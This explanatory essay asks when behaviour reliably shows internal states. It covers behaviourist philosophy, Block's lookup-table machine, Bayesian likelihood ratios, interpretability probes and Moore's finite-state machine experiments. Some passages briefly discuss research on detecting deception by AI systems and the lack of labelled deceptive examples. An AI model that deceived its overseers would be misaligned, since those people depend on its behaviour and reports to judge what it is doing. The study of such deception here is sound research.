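# Inferring Internal States from Behaviour: When Behaviour Is and Is Not a Reliable Indicator

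## What does it take for behaviour to be evidence of an internal state?

An internal state is a condition inside a system, such as a pain, a belief or a goal, that helps cause the system's behaviour and that nobody observes directly. People have to infer such states from indicators, which are observable pieces of behaviour that they take as signs of a state. A doctor may need to infer whether an unresponsive patient is in pain, a psychologist whether a dog remembers where the food went, and an engineer whether a program worked out its right answer or had merely stored it. These inferences usually work well enough between adults who share a language and a kind of body, but they get harder the less the subject resembles the person making them.

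### How far each kind of state lies from behaviour

Of all internal states, abilities are the most closely tied to behaviour. An ability is a capacity to do something, so doing it repeatedly and without help is nearly the best possible evidence of having it. The other explanations to rule out are luck and having seen the answers beforehand.

Beliefs are harder to infer, because no behaviour follows from a belief alone. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may believe that the day will stay dry, or she may not mind getting wet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often work out the third. With animals, the observer can usually fill in the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so a dog's route across the kitchen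 is some evidence of where it believes the food is. This is not possible with language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue text from very large amounts of it), because researchers are unsure what goals a model has, if it has any. They are also unsure what it believes, so a single action fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. Goals are about as hard to infer as beliefs, because inferring a goal from an action requires knowing what the agent thought the action would achieve.

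Observers can close some of this distance by collecting many actions that ought to hang together if one belief lies behind them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with a range of language models. They used 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them the decision whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and put 16 different requests to the model about every case: state a probability, decide on the test, take or refuse a bet at given odds. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stood behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is

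logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α and β are constants that the researchers estimate separately for each request. In words, a higher belief makes a yes more likely, and each request has its own threshold. If the formula holds, an observer can estimate z from some of the answers and predict the others. For the most capable models this worked: the predictions put cases in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. The result is good support for talk of beliefs as a tool of prediction. It will not satisfy a philosopher who holds that a belief requires some internal structure that represents the thing believed, and Smolin and Wilder set that dispute aside.

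Experiences, such as pain or the look of red, are even harder to infer from behaviour than beliefs are. People at least roughly agree about what a belief should lead an agent to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no agreed measure of consciousness, even for researchers who can inspect a system's insides, and that theorists disagree about whether any digital system could be conscious.

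A mechanism, the internal process by which a system turns inputs into outputs, does not fit neatly on the same scale. Behaviour sometimes reveals it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition. One sum from outside the table may be enough to distinguish them. But two different general procedures, both correct, give the same answer to every sum, so answers alone cannot show which one a system uses.

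### What a system would do

A record of behaviour covers only the circumstances that arose. A behavioural disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise, and some behaviourists have held that a mental state is just a set of such dispositions. Fragility is the standard example of a disposition, and a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour ever seems to be necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has.

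On the obvious conditional analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Philosophers have found cases that this analysis seems to get wrong. A fragile glass packed in padding would survive a blow, though it seems as fragile as ever. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. If a man who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear that sound and would respond by tearing the dish apart, then the dish would break if struck, but its breaking would reveal his temper and hardly anything about the dish.

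The philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that these cases refute the conditional. They argue that the padded glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and has kept only the disposition to break when struck without padding. Their opponents find this odd, since wrapping a glass changes nothing in the glass. Without settling the dispute, experimenters can still learn from it to spell out the circumstances of a test, because "it did not break" means little to someone who doesn't know about the padding.

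Dispositions also distinguish between explanations that fit all the behaviour observed so far. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is outside. The dog may intend to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it would keep whining even when its owner plainly did not believe it, it has more likely picked up a habit. Testing this requires an owner who acts sceptical, because watching the ordinary routine for longer will not help much.

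### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, also distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour matches that standard. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal tries to remove the mark when it sees its reflection. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

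Language models provide unusually clear examples because experimenters can test the same competence in two ways. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to English grammar. They showed models pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. They also measured directly which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The direct measurement gave different results, often better ones, because the question also required the model to judge sentences, a skill it doesn't need to follow the grammar.

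Unequal test conditions can also make behaviour misleading evidence. An earlier study found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that success and failure are both defeasible evidence, meaning that further facts can overturn either. They also criticise researchers who study language models for doubting successes far more readily than failures.

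### What a sign is worth

The strength of an indicator depends on two rates: how often systems with the state show it, and how often systems without the state show it anyway. When the indicator appears although the state is absent, that is a false positive. When the state is present although the indicator does not appear, that is a false negative. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the state is present than if it is absent, and Bayes' rule turns it into an update:

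odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 of 200 systems have some state, so the odds start even, and that 90% of the systems with the state show a certain sign, as do 10% of those without it. Then 100 systems show the sign, and 90 of those have the state, so anyone who sees the sign in one of these systems can be 90% confident that it has the state. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

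Suppose the systems that lack the state learn to imitate the sign, until 80% of them show it. As before, 90 of the systems that have the state also show it. Of the 170 systems that now show the sign, 90 have the state, or about 53%, so a system that shows the sign is only slightly more likely than not to have the state. An observer who studied only systems that have the state would never notice the change, because those systems behave as they did before.

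The absence of a sign can also be evidence. On the original figures, 10 systems with the state and 90 without it fail to show the sign, so a system that doesn't show it has a 10% chance of having the state. That is fairly good evidence that the state is absent. But suppose only 40% of the systems with the state show the sign, because the rest cannot or will not. Then 60 systems with the state and 90 without it fail to show the sign, and the chance is 60 in 150, or 40%, which is little different from the 50% the observer started with.

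| | With the state, show the sign | Without the state, show the sign | Chance of the state if the sign appears | Chance of the state if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Widespread imitation | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Many silent cases | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

A sign can therefore be strong evidence when it appears but almost none when it is absent, as in the case with many silent systems. The starting odds also matter. If only one system in a hundred has the state, the original sign, with its ratio of 9, raises the probability to just 8%, because the false positives come from a far larger group. Ratios can be multiplied only when the signs are independent given the state. Two such signs with a ratio of 9 each have a combined ratio of 81, but two signs that a system copied from one source may be no stronger evidence than one.

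Researchers often lack the data to measure how frequently a behaviour occurs with and without an internal state. They need cases in which some other method has already established whether the state is present. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers studying deception by AI systems do not have examples they could confidently label deceptive or honest. Without such examples, researchers can only guess at the likelihood ratio.

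### When the inside is open to view

An artificial neural network is an unusual subject because a researcher who has a copy can read every number in it. The network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights and passes the results on. Training gradually adjusts these weights until the network produces the outputs the trainers want. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing a particular input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change that researchers make to an internal component to see how the output changes.

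Van Duijn and colleagues use a test from child psychology to show how these tools differ. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while Maxi is away, and the question is where Maxi will look for it. A language model that answers "blue" may have kept track of Maxi's belief, or its training text may have contained the story and the answer. A probe can establish whether the model's activations carry information about where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it is. But the model might not use that information, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat an ordinary probe as evidence only of what a researcher can decode. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher changes the encoded belief from blue to green and checks whether the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. If it does,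 the representation probably helps to cause the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues rate this the strongest kind of evidence for claims about a model's cognition, but they find that it is scarce and mostly limited to small models and narrow tasks.

Outside evaluators often have to judge an AI model by its behaviour, as people do with a dog, partly because their access is limited. With black-box access, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it, an auditor can query a system and observe its outputs; white-box access adds internals such as the weights and activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes gray-box access in between, with partial views such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. Outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

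### Two ways to go wrong

Behaviour can lead researchers to infer an internal state that is absent or to miss one that is present. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) uses a well-known example of each error from animal research to warn people who test AI. Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do sums, was responding to cues that his owner gave unknowingly. Researchers made the opposite mistake with dogs. In early experiments, a researcher put a reward in a movable container, took the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs were poor at finding the reward, so researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, which were tracking it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest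 that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

Reducing the risk of inferring a state that is absent tends to raise the risk of missing one that is present, and vice versa. A researcher who demands more proof before accepting a successful test as evidence will dismiss some real states along with the spurious ones, and a researcher who explains away every failed test will never find a state absent. Which risk is greater depends on the subject. Language models are more likely to be credited with a state they lack, because they learn from text full of people describing their feelings and can produce the words for pain whether or not there is any pain. With severe brain injuries, the greater risk is missing a real state, since a patient may be conscious but unable to move a finger.

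## Is behaviour the only evidence that counts?

Anyone who checks guesses about a mind against behaviour is a behaviourist in a loose sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes as unexciting. Three stronger claims go by the same name, and refuting one does not necessarily refute the others. The psychologist John B. Watson held that psychology should study only observable behaviour. The later psychologist B. F. Skinner held that private events such as thoughts and toothaches exist, but that they are more behaviour for psychologists to explain, not the inner causes of what people do. Several philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel and, in a milder form, Gilbert Ryle, held that statements about minds have the same meaning as statements about how bodies behave or would behave.

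### Watson's case against introspection

Early experimental psychologists studied consciousness by introspection, in which observers attended to their own sensations and feelings and reported what they found. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that this method gave them no way to settle disagreements. When psychologists couldn't repeat a result, they blamed the observer, where physicists would have suspected the apparatus. They said observers were introspecting badly if they couldn't make out several degrees of clearness in attention, or if they found a feeling reasonably clear, because feelings were supposed never to be clear. Nobody could say whether there are four colour sensations or one for every just noticeable step along the spectrum, and psychologists also disagreed about whether people can think without mental images. Watson expected them to be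 no closer to agreement on such questions in two hundred years unless they gave up introspection.

Watson had spent nearly twelve years experimenting on animals, and the prevailing view made that work look pointless. Under that view, a researcher who had established what a rat could learn, and how fast, still had to reconstruct the rat's stream of consciousness. Watson proposed dropping this second task. Suppose an animal is fed at a light of one colour and punished at a light of another until it reliably goes to the right one. A psychologist who held the older view would ask whether the animal sees two colours or two greys of different brightness. Watson asked whether it was responding to the difference in wavelength or in intensity, which control experiments can answer.

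Watson wanted to study people in the same way. An experimenter may ask a man to adjust one light until it matches another, but Watson regarded the man's spoken or manual answer as a shortcut, which he called an "abridged behavior method". If he distrusted the answer, for example because the man might have defective colour vision, he would go back to punishing wrong choices and see whether the man could learn to tell the lights apart.

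Watson's argument does not deny that consciousness exists. He said he did not know whether a world of "pure psychics" would be left over after behaviour had been studied, and he asked only to be allowed not to study consciousness. He also admitted that his methods could not yet deal with imagination or reasoning.

This is a strong argument about data. *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) defines methodological behaviourism in these terms, as the doctrine that psychology must rest on behavioural, or at least publicly observable, data. But Watson also wanted to restrict psychology's subject matter, and that doesn't follow, because public data can support or undermine a hypothesis about something nobody has observed. Watson relied on this himself when he suggested that thinking consists of tiny movements of the larynx, while conceding that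 nobody might ever manage to measure them properly.

### Skinner's private events

Skinner thought Watson's kind of exclusion was a mistake. In a 1945 paper, included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* extracts, he wrote of the rule that science must confine itself to public events, "This was never good behaviorism." He considered a toothache as physical as his typewriter, though not public. He wondered how anyone learns the word "toothache", since no teacher can feel the pupil's tooth. His answer was that other people go by the hand on the jaw, the groans and the facial expression. He therefore accepted the ordinary inference from indicator to state, while granting that it is sometimes wrong.

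Skinner refused to treat an internal state as a cause that explains behaviour. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he wrote that a science of behaviour should consider events inside the skin "as part of behavior itself". One reason was that inner causes postpone the explanation. Suppose a man reaches for an object because he classifies it as a wallet. Classifying is also something the man does, and Skinner wanted to know what caused it. He expected to find the answer in the man's surroundings and in what had been rewarded in the past. He also argued more formally that the environment acts on the nervous system, which produces behaviour. If both steps follow laws, then a law connects environment and behaviour directly, and a psychologist can state it without mentioning the nervous system.

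The first argument is too weak, because a cause still explains its effect even when it has a cause of its own. A stone still broke the window even if someone threw it. The argument from the chain is valid, but only an observer who knows the whole history can use it. A doctor beside an unresponsive patient has no record of every event that shaped the patient's nervous system, and may find it much easier to determine the patient's present state.

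Critics also doubted that anyone could derive the law from the history alone, without considering how the subject represents that history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their case, years of reward for eating ice cream have no effect on someone who doesn't recognise the thing in front of him as ice cream. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that children of four or five can produce and understand sentences they have never heard or been rewarded for.

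### Carnap, Hempel and Ryle on meaning

Carnap belonged to the logical positivists, a group of philosophers who wanted to rid science of claims that no observation could test. In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932), he compared the sentences "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited." The first means that the wood has a structure which, among other things, shows no noticeable distortion under a slight load. Few physicists would add that there is also a hidden firmness behind this structure. Carnap wanted psychologists to interpret the second sentence in the same way, as meaning that Mr. A's body, especially his nervous system, is in a condition marked by a fast pulse and breathing, and by a readiness to answer questions vehemently and badly and to make agitated movements.

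His reason was a principle about meaning: "A sentence says no more than what is testable about it." If Mr. A's excitement were something beyond his physical condition, no possible observation would bear on whether he was excited.

One reply is that I feel anger when I act angrily, so another man who acts the same way probably feels it too. Carnap compared this with guessing that a second matchbox contains matches because a similar box did. That guess is reasonable because someone can open the second box, but on the view Carnap was attacking, nobody can check what the other man feels. Asking him would not help, because his answer is one more physical event from which to infer others, and Carnap thought it differed from a barometer reading at most in degree.

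In *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, Crawford argues that it is largely a myth that the positivists thought mental words could be translated into descriptions of outward behaviour by virtue of their meaning alone. Hempel's conditions for "Paul has a toothache" included Paul's words and gestures, but also his blood pressure, his digestion and events in his central nervous system. Nobody could discover by thinking about the word "toothache" that it goes with a certain blood pressure, so the translations must have rested on empirical laws. By 1938 Carnap was also saying that a person with strong self-control might suppress every outward sign of anger, and that anger was not the same thing as the movements it led to. On this reading, the positivists never held that behaviour is the only evidence, and they would have accepted evidence from inside the body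 too.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle stuck to outward behaviour, though he described it in ordinary mental vocabulary and did not try to reduce it to physics. The philosopher Ned Block explains Ryle's view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) using the example of a brittle glass. Calling the glass brittle only means that it breaks easily, not that brittleness causes it to break. Similarly, saying that a woman is in pain only means that she would behave in certain ways in various circumstances. The best reason for this view is that people learn and use words like "pain" by watching one another. Someone who knows nothing about the nervous system can still be right that a friend is in a bad mood.

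### Causes are not collections of their effects

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected to Ryle's kind of analysis, and to any translation of mental states into behaviour alone. Block calls their objection probably the most influential of all. Suppose that wanting an ice cream is a disposition to take one when somebody offers it. A man who wants an ice cream will still refuse it if he believes it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if taking it would put him under an obligation he wants to avoid more than he wants the ice cream. The desire leads to the behaviour only in combination with suitable beliefs and other desires, so the translation has to mention other mental states. A behaviourist can try to translate all these states at once, but then no single state has a behaviour of its own, and different combinations of states may produce the same behaviour.

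Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, offered the names of diseases as a better model of how words like "pain" work. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. When researchers found that a virus caused it, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. The discovery does not seem to have changed the meaning of "polio". If the word had previously meant the symptoms, a doctor who said before the discovery "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because some cases of what he called polio had another cause. Yet it seems plain that he was right. Multiple sclerosis, whose cause was unknown when Putnam wrote, would work the same way. The name means whatever disease is normally responsible for the symptoms, and a patient could have that disease with unfamiliar symptoms or with none. Likewise, pain is what normally causes the wincing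 and cries, not the wincing and cries themselves.

Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" to show how little a person's behaviour could reveal about their pain. The adults feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. If asked, they say in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. A behaviourist may object that their children still cry, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born sharing the ideology. In his last version, the "X-world", people don't even report pain. They pretend not to know what it is, while thinking privately that they cannot stand another minute of it.

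The logical behaviourist objects that nobody could check the last story, and concludes that it is somehow absurd. Putnam replied that the story rules out only a test by overt behaviour, so the X-worlders' brains could still be examined. Finding the electrical pattern that goes with pain in ordinary people would not be enough, since X-worlders might be built differently. He therefore imagined that human brains give off waves which a simple scheme decodes into people's unspoken thoughts, and that the same scheme, applied to X-worlders, yields coherent English about how much it hurts. Unlike an electrical spike, coherent English could not have almost any cause. Scientists reason in the same way when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, without testing a sample from the sun.

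Putnam allowed that later evidence might overturn the conclusion, such as a second set of waves in which the X-worlders gloat over having fooled the Earthlings. This standard seems right, because a researcher has to rule out only the reasonable alternatives. But Putnam's decoder first has to be shown to work on human beings, who know what they are thinking and can say whether the decoding is correct. Without some cooperative subjects, it would be hard to know what the waves meant.

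### Does a state have to make some difference?

Behaviourists have an underrated reply to the super-spartans. Hocutt, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, argues that critics have attacked a view few behaviourists held, that everyone in a given state is disposed to behave in one particular way. Behaviourists usually made the weaker claim that when someone's state of mind changes, what that person would do also changes in some way that others could in principle discover. On this view, super-spartans in pain need not groan, as long as they would behave differently in some way if nothing hurt.

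Stout, in *Behaviourism*, applies this to Putnam's story. The super-spartans have a reason to hide their pain and would show it if that reason lapsed. Putnam had considered a super-spartan who gives up the ideology and starts to wince like everyone else. He thought it absurd that the whole community's claim to feel pain should depend on whether such a convert ever lived. But it doesn't depend on that, because the unconverted have the disposition too, whether or not anything ever brings it out.

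Stout gives a similar answer about a surgical patient who is awake but paralysed. The patient would scream if able to, and so still has the disposition to show pain, just as a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane is still soluble. The remaining problem is a creature that would not show pain in any circumstances, and Stout doubts that such a creature is in pain at all. He suggests that pain is the state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms, and to call a pain unbearable is to say something about how the sufferer is disposed to behave.

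These replies succeed only in part. Stout's patient would scream if it were "both appropriate and possible", but what a person finds appropriate depends on beliefs and desires, so the Chisholm-Geach objection applies again. We should also expect pain to make some discoverable difference if it is an inner cause, and Putnam could accept the same claim about polio, so the claim gives no reason to identify the state with the difference it makes. It is still useful to an investigator as a reason to try other tests when one shows no difference, though it doesn't specify which tests to try or guarantee that anyone will think of the right one.

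### The Turing test as a definition of intelligence

Block accepted the standard objections as refutations of behaviourism about pain, belief and desire, but he noticed that they did not refute a behavioural definition of intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all. That definition descends from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Many people took passing this test as a definition of intelligence.

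Taken literally, the definition makes the test infallible, because any machine that passed would be intelligent by definition. The result also depends on the judge, since a sharp judge might reject a thinking machine for its mechanical style and a gullible one might accept almost anything. Block's example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It responded to the highest-ranking key word in what the user typed, so "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

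Block therefore built the behaviourist a stronger definition before attacking it. He granted that someone could define, without circularity, what makes a reply sensible. He took the judge out. And he replaced dispositions with capacities, which he set out roughly like this:

disposition: if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*

capacity: if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* occurs, it gives output *o*

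An intelligent woman who is paralysed, or who is pretending to be stupid, still has the capacity to answer sensibly, even though she is no longer disposed to. On the new definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

The usual counterexamples do not apply to intelligence. A person who is not in pain can fake it perfectly if they want to badly enough. But it is hard to see how something without intelligence could want to seem intelligent, and then succeed in reply to every possible remark. Pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. If so, the right behaviour is enough to establish at least one internal state.

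### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's counterexample is a machine that has no mental states, so it can't be pretending. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible contribution. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. The machine stores the strings they keep.

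When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored string that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a string that begins A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types. Yet the machine only matches and copies, and Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

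If the programmers knew exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, the machine would be observationally equivalent to her in this test, meaning that no typed question could tell them apart within the hour.

Some arithmetic shows how large the store would have to be. Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens and a conversation 1,000 tokens long, the number of possible strings is

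50,000^1,000 = (5 × 10^4)^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Most of these are gibberish, which the programmers can throw away, and Block left it out of his own estimate. He supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1,500 strings. He also described a machine that needs less storage because it uses a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty turns then multiply the possibilities, so the total falls to about 10^750, which is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

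### Could the behaviourist dismiss the machine?

Block answered the objection that his machine could not exist by saying that it doesn't need to. The behaviourist offered an account of what intelligence is, and one coherent case of the capacity for intelligent behaviour without intelligence refutes that account, however impractical the case. This is a fair reply to behaviourism as a definition of intelligence.

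The size of the table matters in practice, however, because no real machine can hold all those conversations. If a machine copes with a long exchange full of questions that nobody could have foreseen, it must be working out at least some of its replies rather than looking up whole conversations. Passing a long, unpredictable test is therefore good evidence against the lookup-table explanation, even though intelligence doesn't consist in passing it. Passing a short or predictable test is much weaker evidence. Block pointed out that real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match an average person might manage with a modest tree of stored replies and some of Weizenbaum's tricks.

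The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that the definition should take size into account by counting a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without its search growing explosively as the conversation lengthens. Block's seemingly decisive reply was that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so a behaviourist who accepts it has given up behaviourism. He added that the condition is hard to state. If it requires that the explosion never happen, humans may fail it, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion. If postponing it is enough, some version of Block's machine may pass.

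Block also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body, which need not involve a combinatorial explosion. In his opinion, this computer would not be thinking. This second example is much less persuasive than the first, because the computer would reproduce, at least in description, everything that goes on in a brain. Block conceded that this part of his argument was incomplete.

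A behaviourist could say that the conversation is good evidence of intelligence after all, but of the programmers' intelligence. Block agreed that the intelligence on display is theirs. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill at chess. One could object that any machine people design displays only its designers' intelligence. Block's answer is that if a designer builds in general ways of learning and solving problems, the machine's later solutions are its own, whereas a programmer thought of every pun in the look-up machine and put it there.

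As Block saw, the machine's reliance on its programmers' intelligence doesn't fully explain why it has none of its own. If the same tape of conversations had come together by a cosmic accident, there would be no programmers, and the machine would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is match and copy. The programmers' role still matters in practice, because it shows that sensible behaviour may be evidence of intelligence somewhere in its history without being evidence that the system producing it is intelligent.

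Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis. On this view, the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. The fault is hard to find within the hour-long conversation, since the programmers kept only strings with sensible replies, but it could lie outside it. The machine cannot carry on once its strings run out, and it can talk about a cup without being able to pick one out on the table. These shortcomings are a good reason to want tests that go beyond typed conversation.

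Block answered the point about cups by imagining a Martian whose eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, and we wouldn't call the Martian stupid for having such eyes. In principle, programmers could list every series with a sensible movement in response to each, and install the list in a robot. The robot would hand over the cup on request, but it would still be looking up every movement. To keep the sufficiency claim, a behaviourist must either credit this robot with thought or find something incoherent in the story. A longer time limit makes little difference, because the programmers can prepare for any limit, and humans couldn't pass a five-hundred-year test either.

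### What survives

Block (2001), in *Behaviorism revisited*, called behaviourism "a dead doctrine that was abandoned for good reason." That is a fair judgement of behaviourist theories. Psychologists can legitimately test hypotheses about inner processes, and they do, although behaviourism's rule about the subject matter of psychology forbade it. Inner states can cause behaviour even when they have causes of their own. Statements about pain or desire don't translate into statements about behaviour, and being able to converse sensibly does not by itself amount to thought.

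Much of behaviourism is still good practice as a method. Watson was right that evidence should be open to people who disagree, and that experimenters should put humans and animals in conditions as nearly alike as possible. Skinner was right to ask what a subject has learned before crediting it with a clever idea. Carnap's demand for testability is also worth keeping in a weaker form. Anyone who claims that a state is present should be able to say what observation would count against it, and that observation may be of a brain. Functionalism is a respectable descendant of the behaviourist idea that mental states can be defined by what they do. It defines a state by its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other inner states, and unlike behaviourism, it counts inner states among the causes of behaviour.

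Block's argument does not require a thinking being to work the way people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to differ from ours at every level of design. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. His machine example shows only that at least one kind of inner process is too poor to count as intelligent. He said the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with general principles for learning and solving problems, and that he wished he could say more about what that richness was.

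## What can inputs and outputs reveal about a machine in principle?

Block needed only one pair of systems that behave alike but work differently. Mathematics can help determine how common such pairs are and when an experimenter can rule them out. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied these questions for machines simple enough to allow proofs.

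A machine of Moore's kind has a finite number of states and is always in exactly one of them. Each state has a fixed output, such as a lamp being on or off. When the experimenter enters an input, the input and the present state together determine the next state, which may be the same as the present one. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) uses Δ(s, σ) for the state that follows s after the input σ, and F(s) for the output of s. The experimenter sees the inputs and outputs but never the state. These states are much simpler than pains or beliefs, but they count as internal states in the same sense.

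### Moore's four-state machine

Moore's best-known example has four states, two inputs and two outputs.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

The experimenter has this table and one copy of the machine, and wants to know which state the machine started in. If the output is 1 before any input, it started in q4. The other three states all show 0, but one input is enough to separate any two of them. Input 0 separates q2 from q1 and q3, because it takes q2 to q1, which shows 0, and takes the other two to q4, which shows 1. Input 1 separates q1 from q3, because it takes q1 to q3, which shows 0, and q3 to q4, which shows 1.

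The experimenter has to choose a first input without knowing which two states are still in question. Input 0 takes both q1 and q3 to q4. After that, the machine behaves the same way whichever of the two it started in, so no later input can reveal which it was. Input 1 likewise takes both q1 and q2 to q3. If the machine started in q1, every possible experiment therefore leaves at least one other possible starting state. Calude and colleagues report that this result has suggested a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but here the uncertainty arises simply because testing the machine changes its state.

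With a second copy of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter can identify that state by entering 0 into one copy and 1 into the other. If the copies then show 1 and 0 respectively, they started in q1; if both show 0, they started in q2; if both show 1, they started in q3. Engineers can often do this with software because they can copy and restart it, but psychologists can't do it with a person, who has already heard the first question by the time they ask the second.

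A single copy is also enough if the experimenter only wants to know the machine's present state. The experimenter enters 0. If the output changes from 0 to 1, the machine is now in q4. If it stays at 0, the machine is in q1, and if it was 1 at first, the machine is in q2. An experiment can therefore identify a machine's present state while destroying the evidence of its earlier state.

### An unknown machine

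Moore also considered an experimenter who doesn't have the machine's table, and proved that no finite experiment can then identify the machine. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

Such a rival is easy to build. If the experiment on the four-state machine lasted 1,000 inputs, the rival can consist of 1,001 copies of the machine's table plus an extra state that shows 1 forever, making 4,005 states in all. Each input leads to the same state as it would in the original, but in the next copy. From the last copy, every input leads to the extra state. The rival matches the original for 1,000 inputs but must then diverge, because the original never shows 1 twice in a row.

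The rival is contrived, and it needs a thousand times as many states. An experimenter who knew that the machine had no more than four states could rule out the rival at once. A table with four states, two inputs and two outputs can be filled in 4^8 × 2^4 = 1,048,576 ways, and a patient experimenter could eliminate candidates from a list of that length. A bound on the number of states also limits how long a comparison has to last. Two four-state machines have eight states between them, which can be sorted by output, then by the outputs that follow one input, then two, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will. After the first sorting, at most six more splits are possible, so if no sequence of six inputs separates two starting states, no longer sequence will.

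Moore needed a second condition, that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of inputs. Without it, the experimenter may enter a set of states that no input leads out of, and the rest of the machine stays unknown. If both conditions hold, and no two states give the same outputs for every input sequence, experiments can recover the whole machine except for the names of its states.

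These conditions are facts about the inside of the machine that the experiment can't establish. An engineer may know how much memory a chip has, but for a brain, any safe bound on the number of states would be too large to be useful in practice.

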